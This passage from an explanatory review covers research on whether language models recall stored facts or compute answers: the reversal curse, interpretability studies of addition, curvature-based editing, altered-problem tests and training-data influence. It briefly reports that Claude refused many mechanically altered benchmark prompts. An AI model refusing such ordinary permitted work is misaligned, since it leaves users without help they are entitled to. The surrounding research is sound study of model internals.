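where p(v) is the share of people with attribute value v. Only after this plateau did the models begin to link people to their attributes. The plateau ended after roughly 0.43 × N^0.81 training steps for N people, or about 4,800 steps for 100,000 people. Doubling the number of people made it about 1.75 times as long.

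During the plateau, the models were forming the attention pathway from the name to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. They argue that, without this pathway, the corrections from a wrong answer spread over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name.

If some people appear in the training data much more often than others, the pathway forms sooner, but the model then learns the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than a fixed mixture. Earlier work with similar biographies found that a model also needs to see a fact in enough different sentences. Otherwise, it tends to memorize the sentences without being able to use the fact elsewhere.

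Adding facts later is difficult. When the researchers continued training only on new people, the models lost much of what they had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The models also gave confident wrong answers about people they had never seen, starting at the same time as they began to recall facts about people in the training data.

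### The reversal curse

A model can store a fact in a form that lets it recall the fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" was no more likely to name Barrington than a random alternative when prompted with the description. The reversed question has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms can produce a statement that doesn't follow from the original, as when "Paris is in France" becomes "France is in Paris".

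The cause is the order of words in the training text. Training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to predict B from A. For a simplified model, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that this leaves the parameters needed for the reverse link at zero. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training data contained both orders, so the failure is not a misunderstanding of inverse relations such as parent and child. More web text alone won't supply both orders for every fact, because many facts are rare. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore used each training text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which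 greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

In recent models the effect is weaker but still measurable. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Written reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, so a model can often recognise an answer it fails to produce. The web may well contain many of these facts in both orders, so these results don't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts by themselves.

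Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it after reading the Wikipedia text that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. By these criteria, the strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. Part of this difference arises because the test for knowledge requires success on four tasks instead of one. The preceding text, about 100 words long, may also help a model infer the answer.

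Comparing well-known and obscure facts avoids this problem, because the same criteria apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. A wrong answer about an obscure subject therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

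### Right answers without recall

A right answer doesn't prove that the model has the fact either, as with Astrid Lindgren and "Sweden". Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to collect clear examples of exact recall and of three other ways a model may complete a sentence. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

PRISM first checks whether the continuation is a fact of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". If not, the example counts as generic text completion. It then checks whether the answer is consistent across different phrasings of the question. A confident answer must be among the model's top three for at least five phrasings, and an answer that ranks that high for only one counts as guesswork. Finally, PRISM checks for heuristics, which are shortcuts based on surface cues. For instance, it prompts the model with "Astrid Lindgren is a common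 name in the following country:". If "Sweden" is among the top ten continuations, the name alone could explain the answer. It also replaces the name with "She" to find answers that the rest of the sentence suggests.

For examples of heuristics they used invented people, about whom a model can't have stored anything. For exact recall they required a correct, consistent answer with no detected shortcut, about a subject whose Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019. They then repeated the blocking experiment of Geva and colleagues on GPT-2 XL:

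| Type | Example | Fall in probability when the model can't attend to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of → Singapore | about 80% |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in → Russia (correct: Berlin) | about 40% |
| Heuristics | Hirashima Hideyoshi (invented), who has a citizenship of → Japan | little or none |
| Generic text | Nara also enjoyed success in → the | about 7% |

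The result for heuristics is puzzling because a model that infers "Japan" from a Japanese-sounding name has to use the name somewhere. Blocking affects only some layers at a time, so information about the name may already have moved to other positions.

Earlier research usually didn't make these distinctions and treated every right answer as recall. Geva and colleagues based their GPT-2 results on 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers may rest on heuristics. Only about 478, or 40 percent, were free of detected shortcuts and concerned subjects popular enough that the model plausibly stored the fact. Most of the others were about obscure subjects. Even the 478 may include guesses, because the data set has only one phrasing per fact, which rules out the consistency check.

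The three-step account largely holds. The subject's hidden state was even more important in exact recall than in the original study (80 percent against 60), although the other words in the prompt mattered less. But averages over a mixed sample can mislead. In a separate experiment, the researchers located the hidden states that matter most for an answer. In a sample with equal shares of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, importance peaked on average at the subject's last token, as is typical of exact recall, although two thirds of the examples did not show this pattern on their own. A small classifier given such measurements sorted examples into the four types with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance.

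PRISM alone can't settle the Lindgren case. A detected shortcut shows only that the model could have answered from the name, and the model may also have stored the birthplace. People whose names suggest the wrong country make better test cases. If a model consistently describes Kazuo Ishiguro as a British citizen, it is unlikely to have inferred this from his name.

### Recall through written reasoning

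Working through steps seems unnecessary for a question such as who was the tenth king of Nepal, since the answer is a single stored fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, nevertheless found that written reasoning helps with such questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

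pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and data set up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

With so many attempts, some right answers could be luck. An answer with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. But Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning makes models more consistent. In models trained to reason, it also produced the right answer for 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with only 5 to 20 percent of those that were not stored. If reasoning mainly produced more guesses, we would not expect such a large difference.

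Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the simpler EntityQuestions. The long filler also worked better than a single "Let me think.", so the gain didn't come only from switching reasoning on. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

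The content of the reasoning also helps, because related facts make the right one easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model without reasoning answered "Jitari Malla". Given its own list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra, but with filler it named the seventh king.

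The model writes these supporting facts itself, so it can invent them. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each fact separately with access to a search engine. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were right when all the supporting facts were correct, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Harder questions probably widen this gap by causing more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. This is still a correlation, since they did not insert false facts to test the effect. Keeping only attempts with correct supporting facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions.

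## What happens inside a model when it computes an answer?

When a model answers "36 + 59 =" with "95" and writes no intermediate steps, any computation has to happen in the single pass that produces the answer. Short sums are well suited to studying this because the experimenter knows every right answer and can vary one digit at a time.

### 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable property. To find out what a feature responds to in arithmetic, they recorded its activity on all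 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced one another and the final answer.

The trace splits into two paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates another for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

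The last-digit path relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, so one step of the computation is a lookup. The model also uses this table where no sum is written, such as to calculate a citation year that looks like a recalled fact. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 + 9 is active just before the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

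A sum can also be an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27, which it outputs instead.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence or worked out the state first. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

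To test the Texas step, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only associated Dallas with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced that answer. "Austin" is therefore at least partly computed from two recalled facts, and an error in either could make it wrong.

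The intermediate step does not have to appear in the prompt or the answer. In another example, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and the model had to suggest one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

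These examples are selected successes, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. It also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another, and the second network imitates the original imperfectly. The interventions are stronger evidence than the diagrams, because the researchers performed them on Claude itself and observed its answers.

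### The dispute over addition

Researchers disagree about how general the mechanism behind such sums is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers. They studied four models with downloadable parameters, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They mainly used activation patching, which tests whether a component affects the answer by replacing its output with the output it gives for a different prompt.

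In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) in the second half of the network were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to rules like these.

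The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, a larger drop than on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the problem was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. When Llama 3 8B made mistakes, it had enough applicable neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers.

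Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly mechanism, based partly on the same models. They found that the hidden state for a number a between 0 and 99 is close to

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa ÷ T), sin(2πa ÷ T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T hours. The first term, a, grows with the number and stretches the circles into a helix. On such a circle, a model could add two numbers by adding their angles. With T = 10, 36 stands at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The total is 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. With T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees is the position of 95.

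To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with a wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Using the full hidden state for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. When GPT-J adds, attention carries the helices for both numbers to the last position, where feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and later layers convert it into the answer.

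The researchers could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect the network uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The evidence that models place numbers on circles is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they add by rotation. The helix explains other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, less well than addition.

More recent work supports the idea that models compute with circular representations. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on such representations and also answers questions such as which month is six months after August. According to *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent replication on a personal website, probes trained only on sums can also decode the relevant numbers from prompts about weekdays and months.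 This overlap would not be explained by the model memorizing answers to sums and calendar questions separately.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined whether models produce each digit of an answer separately. For each digit position, they selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished one-digit problems, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3, from each other. They then copied the activity of only these neurons from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. When they copied the activity of the units neurons from the second sum into the first, the model produced 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of the first answer and the units digit of the second.

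The intervention often failed. In Llama 3 8B, it changed only the intended digit of the sum in 51 percent of cases for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. But when the intervention made another answer more likely, that answer was mainly the one that differed in the intended digit.

None of these sums involved carrying. In a further experiment, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The answer shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but the original tens digit, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The network must therefore handle carries mainly outside the neurons for the digit that produces them.

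Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the carry itself. They used Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, and had it add three ten-digit numbers. Before the model writes a digit, it has to anticipate how much the columns to the right will contribute. Wen and colleagues call this amount the carry potential:

Φ = r₁ ÷ 10 + r₂ ÷ 100 + r₃ ÷ 1,000 + …

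where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds position is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

The researchers propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. Its errors fit this account, because they cluster where Φ is close to a whole number and are rare halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05. This implies an error rate of about 16 percent at Φ = 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, and practically zero at Φ = 1.51.

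To test the signal's effect, Wen and colleagues shifted hidden states along the line from typical cases with a carry of 1 to typical cases with a carry of 2. In a column whose digits sum to a number ending in 3, this changed the answer digit from 4 to 5. Cases close to the threshold needed a smaller shift than typical ones. The main weakness seems to be the carry rather than the addition within a column. Digits computed from probe readings of the column sum and the carry were correct 86.7 percent of the time. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96 percent, but supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

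### Which findings fit together

Much of the dispute is about the level of description, because the heuristics and the helix can describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall at regular intervals as the numbers or their sum increase. A neuron that peaks whenever the sum ends in 5 responds to the circle with T = 10, and it also counts as one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics.

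The heuristics may also be parts of the digit circuits. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds circuit. They inspected only the highest-ranked neurons and judged their patterns by eye, so the link is plausible but not established. The digit circuits are also far larger than the sets of neurons in the earlier study. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to a digit circuit, compared with 1.5 percent in the earlier study's sets. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that contribute most to the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues included every neuron that was sufficiently sensitive to a digit.

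A continuous carry signal would complement circuits that don't handle carrying themselves. Claude's rough estimate of the sum has a similar effect, since it determines that the answer is 95 and not 85. But these findings come from different models. Llama 3 produces a three-digit answer as one token and must compute all its digits at once, whereas Qwen3 can compute the later digits afterwards, so the two may well have learned different methods.

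Researchers still disagree over whether models add digits by rotation or by looking up the answer in a table. Rotation would treat every pair of digits the same way, while a table needs separate entries for 6 + 9 and 9 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues found such entries in Claude and changed an answer by swapping them. No one in these studies has isolated rotation in a general-purpose language model, so lookup has better direct support, at least for last digits.

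### Removing the flattest directions

In the experiments above, researchers chose a task and looked for the components that perform it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed one kind of component and measured which abilities suffered. This is the Goodfire study that found that arithmetic and fact recall lie between memorized text and logical reasoning.

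The method depends on the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a small change to the parameters in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss has very high curvature in some directions, because a slight change along them stops the model from reproducing the exact wording. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts depend on remain curved. Goodfire explains that a flat direction in this average matters to very few examples.

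Calculating the curvature exactly would require a table with as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. The researchers therefore used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix W of parameters, they collected two sets of statistics from about 20 million tokens of text: how the inputs to W vary together, and how the loss responds to changes in its outputs. Each set yields a list of directions, v₁, v₂, … for the inputs and u₁, u₂, … for the outputs, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, … and λ₁, λ₂, …. The matrix can then be written as a sum of simple components:

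W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where component (i, j) has a curvature of about λᵢ × μⱼ

Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until they accounted for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, they did this to two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
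|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (source text supplied) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions (answered from the parameters) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% |

The gap between open-book and closed-book questions supports the distinction between retrieving facts from the context and recalling them from the parameters. Accuracy hardly fell for common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by as much as 78 percent for rarer types, such as the head of a company.

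The damage to a model's mathematical ability can be narrow, as one word problem shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same reasoning, correctly calculating 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse and setting up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then gave the correct total, 260, but the edited model gave 220. On a difficult set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent in mathematics but stayed at about 26 percent in computer science.

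The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. And a better score on a logic test does not always mean better logic. In one example that the researchers present as an improvement, the models had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". Both wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The original model then joined this to the final "False" with "or" and answered "True". The edited model used "and" and reached the right answer, "False", despite the earlier error.

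### Is arithmetic memorized?

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic but don't decide between them. A model of this size may have memorized the problems, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for ordinary text. Either would produce flat directions, because curvature reflects how widely the model uses a component but not what the component does.

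The first explanation is plausible for small numbers. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and many of their sums must occur on the web. One test in the study consists of two-digit additions and subtractions, so memorized answers could account for part of the loss.

But Baeumel and colleagues also studied OLMo 2 7B, and their results favour the second explanation. When they swapped the activations of neurons that handle one digit of a three-digit addition, the model switched to the intended mixed answer in 44 to 54 percent of cases. If the model had stored "347 + 231 = 578" as a single item, copying a few digit-specific activations should not so often yield 573. There are also so many three-digit sums that the model is unlikely to have seen them all. In the sheep problem, only the tens digit was wrong, as we would expect if the edit had damaged one digit circuit.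 But a single example can't establish this, and Merullo and colleagues did not check whether their edit removed the digit circuits.

The two explanations also overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron as a memorized rule, and Claude's table of one-digit sums is memorized too. A model can combine these stored pieces to solve a problem that was not in its training data. The evidence therefore best supports the view that models compute many sums from memorized parts, although they may recall the most common ones whole. A direct test would apply the edit to both frequent sums and equally difficult rare ones and compare the results.

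### Separating recall from reasoning

In GPT-J, recall and arithmetic use overlapping layers, so the location of the activity does not clearly separate them. Geva and colleagues found that when the model recalls a fact, attention brings information to the last position in the middle and upper layers. When the model adds numbers, this happens in the middle layers. The two processes differ more clearly in which part of the model produces the answer. In recall, the information that attention brings often already contains the answer, whereas in addition the feed-forward layers at the last position construct it. Nikankin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, where a probe could reliably read the result of a calculation only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

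Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a difference in the hidden states instead. They asked GPT-4o to score exam questions by how much reasoning they require, and added sets of school mathematics problems and factual questions. They then recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question and computed the difference between the two averages:

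r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for memory questions

This gives one direction per layer. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reasoning questions mostly lay on one side and memory questions on the other, especially in the middle layers. The pattern held across subjects and in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along this direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's score (0.84, where 1 means identical rankings). Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, lay near the boundary.

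The researchers also shifted hidden states along the direction, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for the others. On the exam questions that require reasoning, accuracy rose from 29.2 to 44.7 percent in Gemma 2 9B but only from 20.8 to 21.7 percent in Mistral 7B. In one example, Llama 3 8B had to say how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. It first reasoned that the wave would travel at a quarter of the original speed. After a shift towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

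This example comes from a set of 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose hidden states lay on the unexpected side. Shifting those states to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. The gain is hard to interpret because accuracy could not fall below zero, and any change that disturbs wrong answers may correct a few of them.

Shifting away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on school mathematics problems with altered numbers than on the original problems, and a small shift even improved accuracy slightly on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original problems in training and partly relied on memory to solve them.

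The direction is less useful for judging a particular answer. Hong and colleagues measured it before the model had written anything, so it mainly reflects the kind of question asked. A model can treat a question as a reasoning problem and still recall the solution. They studied only small models and questions with short answers, and did not test whether the direction also works when a model writes out long reasoning. The findings on addition are narrower still, because they come mostly from artificial sums without surrounding text.

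## How can one test whether an answer was worked out or remembered?

Outsiders can't examine the hidden states of most commercial models, so the most common test for computation uses only questions and answers. The tester changes problems so that remembered answers become wrong but the same methods still solve them. If the model scores lower on the changed problems, memory may have contributed to its original score.

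### Changing the problem

In an old puzzle, a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it reach the top? After seven days and nights it is at 7 metres, so it climbs the last 3 metres on day 8.

| Version | Right answer | Answer from memory of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a snail in a 10-metre well | Day 8 | Day 8 |
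| Paraphrase: a beetle in a 10-metre shaft | Day 8 | Day 8, or an error if the wording is too unfamiliar |
| New number: a snail in a 13-metre well | Day 11 | Day 8 |

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses paired changes of this kind to test models that sometimes solved school mathematics problems without any written reasoning. The models could have computed those answers inside the network or memorized them from leaked test questions. A model that computes should adapt when the meaning of a problem changes and be unaffected by a paraphrase. A model that relies on memory may keep the old answer after the change in meaning and fail on the paraphrase.

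The kind of error can also help distinguish recall from calculation. "Day 8" for the 13-metre well suggests that the model reproduced the familiar solution. "Day 13" looks more like a miscalculation that doesn't account for the snail no longer slipping back once it is out. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

Two earlier studies made the method well known. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for instance by asking for sums in base 9, where 36 + 58 is 105 instead of 94. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) put new names and numbers into school mathematics problems. Both reported that models scored lower on the changed versions, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

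*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants written by hand. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, and worse than people. They often confidently gave the stock solution to the original puzzle even though it no longer fitted, which the paper calls "phantom recall". Among the five models with downloadable parameters, Qwen 2.5 7B solved the most variants (74 of 149) and Mistral 7B the fewest (33). The commercial models in the study date from October 2024 to May 2025.

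The strongest models have done better in more recent tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical alterations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Most leading models did well, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Accuracy in models with downloadable parameters fell by up to 54 percent on average, and by up to 100 percent for some alterations. But the alterations change only the form of a problem, so a model that recognised the original could still recall its answer. A good result therefore rules out dependence on exact wording, but not memory in general.

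*MatheMagic* (2025) generates new questions under altered rules, so remembering the old wording or answers doesn't help. It has nine kinds of transformation, and the study used five test sets of 405 questions each. If one set leaks, testers can generate another.

### Why a lower score is ambiguous

A changed problem may be harder than the original. A model may be able to calculate in base 9 and still make more mistakes than in base 10, as people do. Scrambled text adds the work of unscrambling it, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* attributes some of the failures to the way models split unusual text into tokens. In another of its experiments, models had to solve several independent problems one after another in the same context. Models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems. Memory of published answers can't explain that decline, because the decline depends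 on a problem's place in the sequence.

A comparison group can help to separate the two causes. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 published problems and 70 of 100 altered ones, while people who have seen neither set solve 80 and 70. The altered set is then ten points harder for people, which leaves

(90 − 70) − (80 − 70) = 10 points

that memory might explain. The calculation assumes that the changes make the problems harder for models and people by the same amount. This is doubtful for scrambled text and more reasonable for new numbers of similar size.

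Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made many of their variants as trivial as possible, so extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the errors. But some of the errors came from over-elaboration rather than memory, with a model making a simple puzzle complicated. A model may also treat a small change to a famous puzzle as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant.

An unchanged score is also ambiguous. A model that has seen thousands of snail puzzles may have learned a template that it fills in with new numbers. That is computation by the definitions used here, but the template would not necessarily help with a problem that needs a different method.

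### Leaked test questions

Altered problems are necessary because published test questions often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Even if developers remove exact copies, reworded ones can still affect scores.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) tests for leaks by deleting the question from mathematics problems and leaving only the given information. Models still produced the expected answer in 20 to 40 percent of cases, with GPT-4o highest at 36.61 percent. Their written reasoning was the same as for the complete problems, which the study presents as evidence of memorization. But the missing question is often easy to guess. If Anna buys three boxes of twelve eggs and breaks four, the question is probably how many are left. So these rates are better read as an upper limit on memorization.

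The surest way to rule out a remembered answer is to ask a question that nobody could answer when the model's training ended. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 such problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered both significant and difficult. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works without internet access, using only an offline collection of mathematics papers and tools such as a computer algebra system.

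In the first run, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. If the problems really were unsolved, it could not have remembered these solutions. The failures are not evidence about memory, since mathematicians had not solved the problems either. As solutions appear and enter training data, Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved at the models' training cutoffs.

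### Tracing an answer to training documents

Tests on questions and answers can't identify what a model learned from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore estimated how strongly individual training documents influenced an answer. Deleting text and retraining the model, as Liu and colleagues did, is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

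influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the parameters and f for the log-probability of the answer. L is the loss on the document x, and H is the matrix describing the loss's curvature, which the researchers had to approximate, as in the Goodfire study. The formula estimates how training on the document shifts the parameters and how much that shift changes the answer's probability. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

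They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million training documents. For each model they used 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 simple mathematics problems with written reasoning. The problems included calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line and solving a linear equation.

The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. Answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared in those documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another, but a document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced others too. Ruis and colleagues repeatedly found explanations or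 code for calculating a slope among the 100 most influential documents for most of these problems.

The results suggest that models learn procedures from such documents and apply them to new numbers. This helps to explain why a model may score well on a problem with new numbers but fail when the rules change, since its training data may contain no procedure for the new rules. The evidence covers only three easy kinds of mathematics problem, which the researchers chose because the models solved at least 80 percent of them. The sample also contained only part of the training data, so it may not include the main source of an answer.

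One direct check supported the approximation. When the researchers removed influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's later training data and retrained it, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random documents.

### Classifying answers from internal signals

*RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker test that needs access to the network but not to the training data. A program takes 37 measurements while a model processes a prompt, such as how early in the layers the model's confidence peaks and how narrowly its attention heads focus. Four classifiers then vote on whether the prompt leads to recall or reasoning, with a reported accuracy of 93 percent.

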